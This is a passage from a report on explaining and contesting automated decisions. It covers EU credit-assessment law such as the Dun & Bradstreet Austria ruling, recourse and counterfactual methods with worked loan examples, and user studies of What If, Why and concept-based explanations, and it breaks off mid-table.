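Interviews with 30 other professionals suggest why describing the model was not enough. They already had their own views on which inputs matter for diabetes, so a ranking of inputs gave them nothing to act on. One asked for the steps that would reduce a patient's risk. The description of the data was more useful because it revealed problems they could recognise. One participant saw a suspicious number of zeros and thought the fault might lie in the system rather than the patients. Another wanted to start from a simple summary and drill down.

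Here professionals could act on what they found and get a response within the same session. But a higher accuracy figure is not always an improvement. If a nurse excludes everyone over 80 from the training data, one of the paper's examples, the model is not trained on patients of that age. Some participants worried about such mistakes and suggested that a group of nurses and doctors should approve each change. The project involved 174 healthcare experts, counting a third study, according to *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024).

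### Seeing flaws without being able to fix them

Few people can edit a model's training data, and many can't report an error. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested how people react to seeing a model's flaws with or without a way to give feedback. In each of two experiments, 180 people recruited online imagined using a model to sort their boss's emails into hockey and baseball. Half of them saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction. A third of all participants could correct the model's answers, a third could tell it which words to look for, and the rest could give no feedback. The model was right about 76.5% of emails in the first experiment and 94.4% in the second.

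With the weaker model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. The least satisfying combination was therefore an explanation without feedback. The experiment found no significant sign that explanations did more harm when people couldn't give feedback, although Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected people to be frustrated by seeing errors they couldn't fix. In their written answers, people complained mainly that the model wasn't good enough. It got almost a quarter of emails wrong, so their lower trust was reasonable.

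With the better model, neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. People trusted the model less when they had to name the important words without seeing the model's own choices than when they had neither explanations nor feedback.

After the experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each participant's feedback separately. Corrections to 20 emails raised the weaker model's accuracy to 83.6% on average, and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. For the better model, the gain was at most 1.4 percentage points. People who had seen explanations gave no better feedback than people who hadn't. This weakens one of the paper's reasons for offering explanations and feedback together, that explanations can show people how to fix a model.

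Participants never saw these improvements, so their answers reflect their assumptions. Among those who had given the weaker model feedback, 82% expected it to correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. So did 53% of those who had given none, although the model had nothing new to learn from. Several wrote that such programs improve just by being used. A doctor or teacher who believes this may notice a wrong dose or course placement and see no need to report it.

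## Contesting a credit refusal

Unlike doctors and teachers, who can overrule their software or ask a colleague, a customer who fails a credit check cannot overrule the result. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in court documents, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to a court in Vienna, it also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal. CK therefore could not tell what to change or dispute.

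The agency refused to say more, arguing that the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but the dispute over what it had to disclose continued. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must disclose to someone in CK's position.

### What the company has to explain

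Under the GDPR, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The Vienna court had asked an expert what this meant in practice. The expert said the agency would have to disclose the personal data it used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value it assigned CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. It would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

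The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The company must do this even if the calculation is complicated, and providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. This seems right for a model like the law-school one, which has 941 weights, but many applicants could check a formula with three inputs on a pocket calculator.

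The ruling also brings counterfactuals into the law. The Court of Justice said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The ruling doesn't require companies to give this kind of explanation or to build an interactive tool. The judges also didn't specify which changes a company should describe. If the agency told CK that she would have passed with a different date of birth, she could use this only as grounds for a complaint, like the law student whose predicted grade depended on race.

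The Court of Justice linked the explanation to Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to have a human intervene in certain automated decisions, to express their point of view and to contest the result. It reasoned that people cannot use this right properly unless they first understand the reasons for the decision. A practical test of an explanation is therefore whether it gives the person something to dispute, which "equal weighting" does not. People also have separate rights to see their data and to have errors corrected. If the Vienna court confirms that the result the agency gave CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain the difference.

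The agency also could not withhold an explanation merely by claiming secrecy. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote about it to the trade body for financial service providers.

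CK may therefore never see the formula, but somebody independent can compare it with the explanation she received. This check is valuable because a plain-language explanation can be wrong, as when employees read in one generated by a language model that their experience counted against them. But the check happens only if the dispute reaches an authority or a court.

### Article 86 and the new credit rules

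The GDPR's right to contest covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a bank employee genuinely weighs a score against other evidence, the decision may fall outside it. The EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions. Under *Article 86*, in the updated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can request an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's trade body, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

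Article 86 gives no right to contest the decision, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right to an explanation. It would probably add little for CK, who could rely on the GDPR. An article from the research group AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact for this reason. It should matter more to people refused credit by a bank employee who used an AI score.

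Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. For systems in Annex III, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which keeps the Act's general starting date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date has not moved, and *Article 86* on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026.

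It is less certain whether applicants can already use the article. A bank might argue that it has no high-risk system until the classification rules apply in December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The amended text does not settle the point. Under the amended text, a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A literal reading could let a bank keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 for years.

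For loans, a newer consumer law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), is more useful. It lets applicants ask the lender for human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. They can obtain a clear explanation, give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must also tell the applicant about the automated processing and how to contest the result. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

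| Law | Decisions covered | Explanation | Review by a person | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated, with significant effects | Yes | Yes | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on a listed high-risk system, with significant adverse effects | Yes | No | August 2026 |
| Consumer credit directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Yes | Yes | November 2026 |

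### Two ways to reverse the same refusal

A refused applicant can change their situation, which is recourse, or dispute the decision. Suppose that a bank scores applications with the following formula, where income and the loan are in units of €10,000, and approves any score of 0 or more:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{missed payments} - \text{loan}$$

An applicant earns €40,000 a year, has two missed payments on file and wants to borrow €30,000. The score is 8 − 6 − 3 = −1, so the bank refuses.

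| Change | Income | Missed payments | Loan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Earn €5,000 more | 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Borrow €10,000 less | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Remove one wrongly recorded missed payment | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

All three changes bring approval, and a counterfactual search does not distinguish between them, but they are very different for the applicant. Earning more or borrowing less is recourse, which requires effort or sacrifice from the applicant. Removing the wrong entry is a successful objection, in which the bank corrects its record and the applicant's circumstances stay the same.

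For recourse, the search should consider only changes that the person can make. Let $A(x)$ be the actionable set, meaning all the combinations of inputs that this applicant could bring about from their present situation $x$. The counterfactual formula from the beginning of the report then becomes

$$\min_{x' \in A(x)} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

The only addition is the condition that $x'$ must belong to $A(x)$. The other symbols mean the same as before.

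Suppose the applicant could earn at most €3,000 more and needs to borrow at least €25,000. The two missed payments are in the past, so their number cannot change. Earning €3,000 more gives a score of −0.4, and borrowing only €25,000 gives −0.5, so neither change is enough alone. Together they give 8.6 − 6 − 2.5 = 0.1, and the bank approves the loan. But if the applicant needs at least €28,000, the best possible score is −0.2 and no solution exists. The tool should then report that it found no way to get this loan. Without the actionable set, it would recommend a pay rise that the applicant cannot get.

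To contest the data, the applicant needs to show that the inputs on file, $x_{\text{file}}$, differ from the correct ones, $x_{\text{true}}$, for example with a bank statement proving that a payment arrived on time. The bank then has to compute $f(x_{\text{true}})$. This objection doesn't require a search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

It also makes sense to check the file before planning recourse. Someone who trusts the record might borrow €20,000 instead of €30,000 to get approved. With the error corrected, they could borrow up to €50,000, since 8 − 3 − 5 = 0. A recourse tool that treats the file as correct can therefore make applicants make up for a mistake that isn't theirs. A simple remedy would be to show people their data and ask whether it is right before suggesting changes.

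An applicant may object to a refusal even when the data are correct. They might accept both missed payments but argue that three points for each is too harsh, or that both happened during a hospital stay. The bank can't deal with these objections by amending the record, so it needs someone who can question the rule or make an exception to it.

### Letting applicants define what they can change

The bank's developers don't know whether a particular applicant could find a better-paid job or manage with a smaller loan. In 2023, Wang and colleagues presented *GAM Coach*, an interactive tool that lets applicants supply this information. It works with generalized additive models (GAMs), which score each input separately and add up the points. The bank's formula above is a simple example. In most GAMs the contributions follow curves instead of straight lines, so an extra €5,000 might add many points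 at a low income and almost none at a high one.

Because the contributions add up, the tool can calculate in advance how many points each possible change would gain. It then looks for the cheapest combination that closes the gap:

$$\min \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}\,v_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j,k} g_{jk}\,v_{jk} \ge G, \quad \sum_k v_{jk} \le 1 \text{ for each } j$$

Here $v_{jk}$ is 1 if the plan includes change $k$ to input $j$ and 0 otherwise. The change gains $g_{jk}$ points and has difficulty $c_{jk}$, and $G$ is the number of points the applicant is short. The last condition prevents the plan from giving the applicant two different incomes. Applicants can mark an input as hard to change, which raises $c_{jk}$, or limit its range, which removes some of the options. In effect, they set the limits of $A(x)$ themselves and can change them whenever they dislike a plan.

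In the user study, 41 participants found the tool usable and useful, and they preferred personalised plans to generic ones. Some also discovered patterns in the model that contradicted common sense, which might have given them grounds for an objection. These findings are compatible with the experiment in Karlsruhe, where students with sliders for steering a counterfactual search learned no more than students without them. Those students had to work out how the model behaved, whereas an applicant needs only one plan that suits them and knows things about their own life that the program doesn't. The study did not test whether anyone carried out a plan or got a loan, so it supports giving applicants control over choosing a plan but doesn't show that the plans work.

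*GAM Coach* helps only with recourse. An applicant who spots a wrong entry while using such a tool still needs somewhere to report it.

### What a workable objection procedure needs

For the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment, a procedure needs at least four parts:

1. **Access to the data and reasons.** The applicant needs to see the date and creditor for each missed payment and how much the entries lowered the score. "Insufficient credit history" would not lead them to the error.
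2. **A channel for objections.** They must be able to dispute a particular entry, attach a bank statement and explain circumstances that the form did not ask about.
3. **A reviewer with authority.** Someone must be able to correct the entry, run the model again and approve the loan against the model's output.
4. **A reply.** The applicant should learn within a stated time what the reviewer changed and why, or why the reviewer changed nothing.

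The third part is difficult when two companies share the decision, as in CK's case. The phone operator's employees could have offered her a contract, but only the credit agency's employees could correct the agency's records. Each company could truthfully have told her to ask the other, so a good procedure would require the companies to pass the objection on and to reconsider the refusal after a correction.

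In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink and colleagues draw on a literature review to propose a broader framework of features that make a system responsive to human intervention. *Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (Tsiakas and Murray-Rust, 2024) summarises the framework as including interactive controls, explanations and requests for intervention. Alfrink and colleagues also include built-in safeguards and tools for outside scrutiny, and recommend that organisations check quality after launch and involve third parties in oversight. These additions address a weakness of individual complaints, which is that customers who never ask will never get a correction. If a software update records thousands of punctual payments as late, it makes little sense to wait for each customer to find the error.

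Their framework combines ideas from other work, and it does not establish which features help most. Freedman and colleagues propose a more technical method in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a strength between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule combines the strengths into a verdict. People can contest the verdict by changing a strength or adding an argument, which changes the calculation itself. They tested the method on checking factual claims, but a loan can illustrate how it works.

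Under one standard rule, a statement starts with a base strength $b$. If its supporting arguments have strength $s$ and its opposing arguments have strength $a$, its final strength is

$$\begin{cases} b - b\,(a - s) & \text{if } a \ge s \\ b + (1 - b)\,(s - a) & \text{if } s > a \end{cases}$$

Suppose the statement "the bank should approve this loan" has a base strength of 0.5. A steady income supports it with a strength of 0.5, and missed payments count against it with a strength of 0.8. The difference is 0.3, so the statement's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. This is below 0.5, so the system refuses the loan. The applicant then adds a bank statement as an argument against the missed payments. If it has a strength of 0.6, the strength of the missed-payments argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. The statement's final strength rises to 0.59, and the system approves the loan.

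The applicant can follow how the objection changed the outcome, which few scoring models allow. But the outcome depends on the strength of 0.6 that somebody assigned to the bank statement. At 0.2, the result would be 0.43 and the refusal would stand. Whoever sets that number, whether the bank or the applicant, can therefore decide whether an objection succeeds. The method makes the disagreement visible, but a person with authority still has to judge the evidence.

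### What people want after a refusal

Most research on contestability measures how fair a procedure seems to people. In the central experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues had 267 people consider automated loan decisions with high or low stakes. They varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision.

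Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and the chance to contest the decision made them rate the procedure as fairer. Both ratings contributed to people's overall sense of fairness, so an explanation and an appeal each added something the other did not. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. One plausible reason is that oversight alone gives applicants nothing to do, since a bank employee can monitor the model without ever hearing from a customer.

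In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between review processes for algorithmic decisions. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick outcome. This is compatible with the loan experiment, which found no effect of human oversight, because reviewing a case at the applicant's request is a different job from supervising the system. Their reasons included dignity, an accurate understanding of their situation and a better chance of getting the result they wanted. The last reason matters when banks or researchers use fairness ratings to choose between procedures, because the ratings may partly reflect people's hopes of a better result.

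In the later paper *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita and colleagues looked more closely at the people who make these decisions. They interviewed 21 people about automated rule enforcement, then ran an experiment with 223 participants, varying the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest people thought the decision-maker was, and these impressions influenced how fair the decision seemed. Telling applicants that "a human will review your case" may therefore be too vague, because they also need to know who the reviewer is and what qualifies that person to judge.

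These preferences can conflict. Participants in the loan experiment wanted enough information to understand the decision but not so much that it overwhelmed them. They wanted both human involvement and a fast answer, and both attention to personal circumstances and the same rules for everyone. No interface can remove the last conflict. If a reviewer forgives missed payments because of a hospital stay, another applicant with the same score but no hospital stay will get a different decision. The reviewer can at least record the reason, so that later applicants who were in hospital get the same treatment.

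None of these studies measured whether an objection led to a corrected record or a better decision. An appeal button might raise fairness ratings as much when nobody reads the appeals as when a careful reviewer does, at least until people have used it.

### Gaming and expired advice

Lenders reasonably worry that applicants who are told how to get approved could raise their scores without lowering their risk. For example, an applicant could borrow €20,000 from the bank and the other €10,000 from a relative, which would raise the score from −1 to 0 but leave the total debt the same. The diabetes dashboard had a similar problem, since a lower score there did not necessarily mean better health.

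The risk that applicants will give false information is a reason to verify what they report and to choose inputs that are hard to fake. It is a weaker reason to withhold explanations, because people who have raised their income need the same information as those who falsely claim to have done so. This concern hardly applies to correcting errors in the data. An applicant who proves that a payment arrived on time makes the model's input more accurate, which also helps the bank.

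SCHUFA, the best-known German credit agency, has gone much further than the EU ruling requires. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reported in March 2026 that consumers can see the criteria behind its new score and even calculate the score themselves. SCHUFA says on its website that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time. That would have spared CK the confusion of being refused despite a good score. SCHUFA evidently judged the risk of people gaming the score acceptable, although it may be too early to know whether it was right.

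The new score also shows how advice can become outdated. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. Some had fallen from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", and one person called the drop neither transparent nor justified. The complaints don't establish how common such drops were, and a label may not mean quite the same on the new scale as on the old one. Publishing a formula helps people understand their current score, but the same behaviour may still earn a different score next year.

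Following advice can leave an applicant worse off if the bank changes its scoring rule in the meantime. Suppose our applicant spends a year raising their income to €45,000, while the bank increases the penalty for each missed payment from three points to four. The new score is 9 − 8 − 3 = −2, which is further from approval than before the pay rise. Correcting the record would have led to a higher score, since one missed payment and the original income give 8 − 4 − 3 = 1 under the new rule.

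A bank could put an expiry date on its advice and promise to apply its current rule until then. It would lose money if that rule approved too many people who don't repay, so it would probably keep the period short. A three-month promise is of little use to an applicant who needs a year to make the recommended change. At the very least, the bank should say that the advice holds only for the present model, and it could test each recommendation on a planned replacement before sending it.

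### Winning without getting an answer

A right to contest also depends on someone enforcing it. A data protection authority sided with CK, and the 2019 court ruling in her favour became final. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough. According to the Court of Justice, the agency had provided no additional information since the ruling. CK had to go to court again, and in 2022 the Vienna court referred its questions to the Court of Justice.

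The answer came in February 2025, more than five years after she had won, and the case then went back to the national court. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, notes that the Court does not decide the dispute itself. Few people would go through all this for a €10 phone contract, and a company that expects customers to give up has little reason to answer them properly.

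Banks and credit agencies could make their procedures easier to judge by publishing how many objections they receive, how long they take to reply and how often they change a record or a decision. A low rate of reversals could mean either that the model is accurate or that reviewers approve its decisions regardless of the evidence. An outside auditor could find out which by rechecking the evidence in a sample of rejected objections.

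## An exercise detector with three sensors: What If questions that taught nothing

A wearable device takes new readings every few seconds, and its owner can change them by starting to run, whereas a credit record changes slowly and the customer sees it only on request. In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) used a simulated wearable device to compare Why, Why Not, What If and How To explanations. The device measured body temperature, heart rate and pace to infer whether the wearer was exercising. Across two experiments, 211 people studied examples of its output and then took a test on how it worked. Most of them received one of the four types of explanation with the examples.

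The device used a decision tree, a model that compares one input with a threshold, uses the result to choose the next comparison, and repeats this until it reaches an output. The tree below is invented but uses the same three inputs. Each row is one path through it.

| First comparison | Next comparison | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate 100 or less | Pace 6 km/h or less | Not exercising |
| Heart rate 100 or less | Pace above 6 km/h | Exercising |
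| Heart rate above 100 | Body temperature 37 °C or less | Not exercising |
| Heart rate above 100 | Body temperature above 37 °C | Exercising |

Suppose the wearer has a body temperature of 36.8 °C and a heart rate of 120, and is walking at 4 km/h. These readings follow the third path, so the output is "not exercising". A short procedure can answer each of the four questions about them.

| Question | Procedure | Answer |
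|---|---|---|
| Why? | List the conditions on the path that the reading followed | Heart rate is above 100 and body temperature is not above 37 °C |
| Why not "exercising"? | Find the path to that output with the fewest unmet conditions, and list those | Body temperature is not above 37 °C |
| What if the pace were 8 km/h? | Run the tree on the changed reading | Not exercising |
| How to get "exercising"? | List the paths that end in that output | Heart rate above 100 and temperature above 37 °C, or heart rate 100 or less and pace above 6 km/h |

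Only Why Not requires a search. Write $x$ for the reading, $y'$ for the other output, $\mathcal{P}(y')$ for the paths that lead to it and $u(P, x)$ for the conditions on path $P$ that the reading fails to meet. The program chooses

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(y')} |u(P, x)|$$

and shows the user $u(P^*, x)$. This is a counterfactual search in which the distance is the number of unmet conditions. The fourth path has one unmet condition and the second has two, so the answer comes from the fourth.

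The Why answer gives two exact thresholds from the tree, the Why Not answer gives one, and the What If answer gives none. The What If answer could also easily mislead. Someone who sees that doubling the pace changes nothing may decide that pace is irrelevant, although pace determines the result whenever the heart rate is 100 or less.

### What people learned from each type

In the first experiment, with 53 people, Why and Why Not explanations both led to better results than no explanation. But participants already knew a lot about exercise, which made them imprecise about the thresholds. Someone who knows that running raises the heart rate can get many answers roughly right without noticing whether the cut-off is 100 or 115.

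In the second experiment, with 158 new participants, Lim and colleagues replaced the names of the inputs with A, B and C, and the names of the outputs with a and b. Participants got 80.0% of the test right with Why explanations, 74.2% with Why Not explanations and 61.7% with no explanation. What If explanations were indistinguishable from no explanation on every measure. How To explanations only helped people recognise the type of rule the system used.

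If the five groups were about the same size, each had around 30 people, so a small benefit from What If could have gone unnoticed, though one as large as the 18 percentage points for Why would probably have been detected.

The result for How To is more surprising, because its answers can contain as many thresholds as a Why answer. People may have learned more from Why answers because these show which comparisons decided a case they have just seen, and after a dozen cases the same few thresholds have come up repeatedly. A list of conditions for a wanted output does show that the rule consists of thresholds joined by "and", which would account for the one thing that How To participants learned, but they would still have to work out how the list applies to a given reading. The interval counterfactuals of Röber and colleagues also gave people ranges to remember, and did not help them predict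 the model's later estimates.

### Twelve trials among 250 combinations

Participants who used What If had 12 trials to explore 250 combinations of input values, so they could see less than 5% of them. Many of their choices were uninformative, and some participants wasted trials by entering values that the inputs could not take.

Twelve trials could in principle be enough to identify the rule, but only if they are well chosen. Each trial gives one of two outputs, so 12 of them can distinguish between up to $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ rules. If a person knew the shape of the tree and each of its three thresholds could be in any of ten places, there would be only 1,000 rules to choose between.

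Suppose someone wants to find the heart-rate threshold in the invented tree. They fix the temperature at 38 °C and the pace at 4 km/h, try a very low and a very high heart rate, and then keep testing the middle of the range that remains.

| Trial | Heart rate | Output | Where the threshold can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Not exercising | 60 or higher |
| 2 | 140 | Exercising | 60 to 140 |
| 3 | 100 | Not exercising | 100 to 140 |
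| 4 | 120 | Exercising | 100 to 120 |
| 5 | 110 | Exercising | 100 to 110 |

Another person also makes five trials but chooses readings that look like typical cases.

| Trial | Heart rate | Temperature | Pace | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 36.5 °C | 2 km/h | Not exercising |
| 2 | 150 | 38.5 °C | 12 km/h | Exercising |
| 3 | 70 | 36.6 °C | 3 km/h | Not exercising |
| 4 | 140 | 38.0 °C | 10 km/h | Exercising |
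| 5 | 160 | 39.0 °C | 14 km/h | Exercising |

All five outputs match common sense, which may be reassuring, but they reveal almost nothing about how the device decides. If it uses heart rate, the threshold could be anywhere from 70 to 140. The outputs would also be the same if the device used only temperature or only pace.

Changing one input at a time is good practice, but here it works only from some starting points. If the first person had started from the original reading, with a temperature of 36.8 °C and a pace of 4 km/h, the output would have been "not exercising" at every heart rate, because both branches at the threshold of 100 lead to the same output. To find the threshold, a person must first have changed the temperature or the pace, and nothing on the screen would suggest this. The linear admissions model, with which sliders did help people, does not have this problem, since changing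 an input has the same effect on the total whatever the other inputs are.

### How well people choose their trials

People search inefficiently even when they know that only one thing matters. In *Human Active Learning* (2008), Castro, Kalish and colleagues showed 33 students pictures of alien eggs whose shapes ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs hatched snakes and smooth ones hatched birds, and the students had to find the threshold between the two. Unlike Lim's participants, who had three unnamed inputs, the students knew that the eggs differed along a single scale.

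If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the outcomes are reliable, a person who always tests the middle of the remaining range will, after $n$ trials, have an error of at most

$$2^{-(n+1)}$$

With examples spread evenly over the scale, the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. After 12 trials it is about 0.08, compared with about 0.0001 for the faster method. On a heart-rate scale from 60 to 140, those errors are nearly seven beats per minute and about a hundredth of a beat per minute.

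Fourteen of the students chose which eggs to hatch, 13 saw eggs picked at random, and everyone had 45 eggs per session. Choosing helped when the outcomes were reliable but made no visible difference when 40% of the eggs hatched the wrong animal. Even with perfectly reliable eggs, the students who chose did far worse than the best possible strategy. Castro and colleagues fitted a curve to these students' errors. Its slope implies that the error halved about once every 22 eggs, whereas testing the middle of the remaining range each time would halve it with every egg.

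Some of this gap may exist because the students could barely distinguish by eye two eggs that were 0.06 apart on the scale, which limited how much their guesses could improve. People who type numbers into a What If form don't have this problem, but they usually have several inputs to vary and don't know which ones matter.

Software could choose the trials instead. The remaining six students watched an algorithm pick the eggs, and when outcomes were unreliable, they made much better guesses than students who chose for themselves. But nearly all of them had noticed that the algorithm's eggs got closer and closer to the threshold, and they simply gave its latest egg as their answer. Castro and colleagues doubt that these students had otherwise learned where the threshold was. A What If tool that suggested the most informative change would save users wasted trials, but they might copy its conclusions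 in the same way.

### When the aim is to make something happen

Lim and colleagues caution that their participants had to learn how a system worked, and suggest that What If and How To questions may be better suited to getting a system to do something. A wearer whose bicycle ride isn't being counted as exercise needs only one change that gets it counted, not an understanding of the whole tree.

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested a task like this with an early version of the alien-feeding game. Players made 12 feeding decisions, each time choosing zero to six leaves of each of five plants, which makes 16,807 possible meals. A model then computed whether the pack of aliens grew or shrank. After every second decision, all players saw a summary of their last two meals and the results. Half also saw a counterfactual for each meal, which was a similar meal that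 would have produced a better result.

In the first of two experiments, the pack's growth depended on three plants. More leaves of plant 2 helped, up to five, but only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. By the last decision, none of the 19 players without counterfactuals had increased their pack from its minimum of two aliens. The 20 players with counterfactuals improved steadily and were significantly ahead from the ninth decision onwards. In the second experiment, with 43 players, plant 5 no longer mattered. Some players without counterfactuals made progress, but players with counterfactuals were still ahead from the fifth decision onwards.

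Kuhl and colleagues contrast this success with the failure of What If in the 2009 study. They suggest that their game was more engaging and let people act on what they had learned between rounds, while Lim's participants went through one explanation after another before a separate test. But the players without counterfactuals played the same game, with the same alternation of action and feedback. They also chose their own inputs and saw the outputs, which is what a What If explanation provides. In the harder version, they learned as little as Lim's What If participants did. The counterfactuals that helped the other half answered a How To question. The two studies therefore have similar results for What If but different results for How To, a difference that Lim's caveat about the task would explain.

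By a rough calculation, only about 9% of meals in the first experiment had amounts of all three plants in the range where plant 2 helps, so a player choosing at random would have had a one in three chance of missing that range in all 12 decisions. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 20% of meals and a 6% chance of missing the range. The game also made the search harder by stopping packs from shrinking below two. Once a pack was that small, a slightly bad meal and a terrible one had the same result, so players couldn't tell whether they were getting closer.

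These players knew that the feedback summaries did not help them. In the harder version, they agreed that they understood the feedback, with an average of 4.1 on a five-point scale, but rated its usability at 1.2.

### Inputs that people can switch on and off

A more recent experiment used inputs that had no thresholds to find. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a type of model that first detects whether certain recognisable features, called concepts, are present, and then computes its prediction from those concepts alone. For photographs of sparrows, the six concepts included a striped chest and a white throat, and the model predicted which of two species the bird was. For emails, they included time pressure and a request to reply, and the model predicted whether the email was fraudulent.

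Six on/off concepts allow only 64 combinations, and six clicks are enough to try changing each concept once. The second stage is linear, so the effect of changing one concept doesn't depend on the others. Together, these properties remove nearly everything that made the exercise detector difficult to explore.

The 705 participants each classified ten items, 363 of them working with emails and 342 with birds. The model classified eight of the ten correctly. One group worked without the model, a second saw only its prediction, a third also saw the detected concepts, and a fourth could switch the concepts on and off and watch the prediction update.

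| Accuracy | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Prediction only | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

In each study, about a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. The others used the feature sensibly. In the bird study, they switched 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. In the email study, they switched 22% and 9%. People in the bird study were right on 88% of the items where they changed at least one concept and on 79% of the others. In the email study, the two rates were nearly the same, at 82% and 83%.

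Bogani and colleagues conclude that interaction helps when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people use the controls. For example, most people can see whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but they may disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure.

The evidence that the controls helped is weaker than this suggests. People who could change the concepts did no better overall than people who could only look at them. In the bird study, the controls gave a significant advantage over the prediction alone only after the researchers excluded everyone who hadn't used the controls, which raised the group's accuracy to 86%. Judging from the figures, the excluded people averaged about 77%, slightly less than those who saw only the prediction. They may have been less attentive, and the comparison group still included its inattentive members. Bogani and colleagues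 recognise this problem and reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. That is a fair point, but attentiveness may matter more for comparing sparrows than for reading emails.

If the benefit is real, it probably comes from letting participants correct the model's input, which they could not do with the exercise detector. A participant in the bird study who switches on "striped chest" has seen the stripes in the photograph, so the new prediction is based on better information than the old one. Lim's participants had no wearer to look at, so a changed value of A was only a hypothetical reading. The same button can be used to explore a model or to correct its input, and people in the bird study seem to have used it mostly for correcting.

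### What three simulated inputs leave out

The 2009 study is still the most direct comparison of the four question types, but its conditions made Why explanations unusually easy. With three inputs and a decision tree, a program can read the exact reasons for an output from a single path, and they fit into one sentence. A model with hundreds of weights has no such path, so a Why answer has to be an approximation, such as a list of SHAP values. The low score for What If doesn't depend on how easy the Why explanations were, and with more inputs, informative trials would only be harder to find.

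Lim and colleagues also simulated the readings, and participants never had to judge whether the device was right or do anything about a mistake. A real wearer knows whether they are exercising, so they can recognise a wrong output immediately. They can also ask a What If question by running up a flight of stairs and seeing whether the display changes, which can't produce an impossible combination of values. But a runner's heart rate, temperature and pace all rise together, as in the second person's five trials, so the wearer would learn that running counts as exercise but not which threshold the device had used.

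## A phone application that let users drill down to its sensors

The exercise detector had three simulated inputs. Two years later, Lim and Dey built Laksa, a prototype phone application that used a microphone, an accelerometer (a movement sensor), Wi-Fi signals and a calendar. It showed family, friends and coworkers whether the phone's owner was available, semi-available or unavailable, so they could decide whether to call. Owners and contacts could drill down from this status to the sensor evidence.

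Laksa inferred or looked up six facts about the owner's situation, which Lim and Dey call contexts.

| Context | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|
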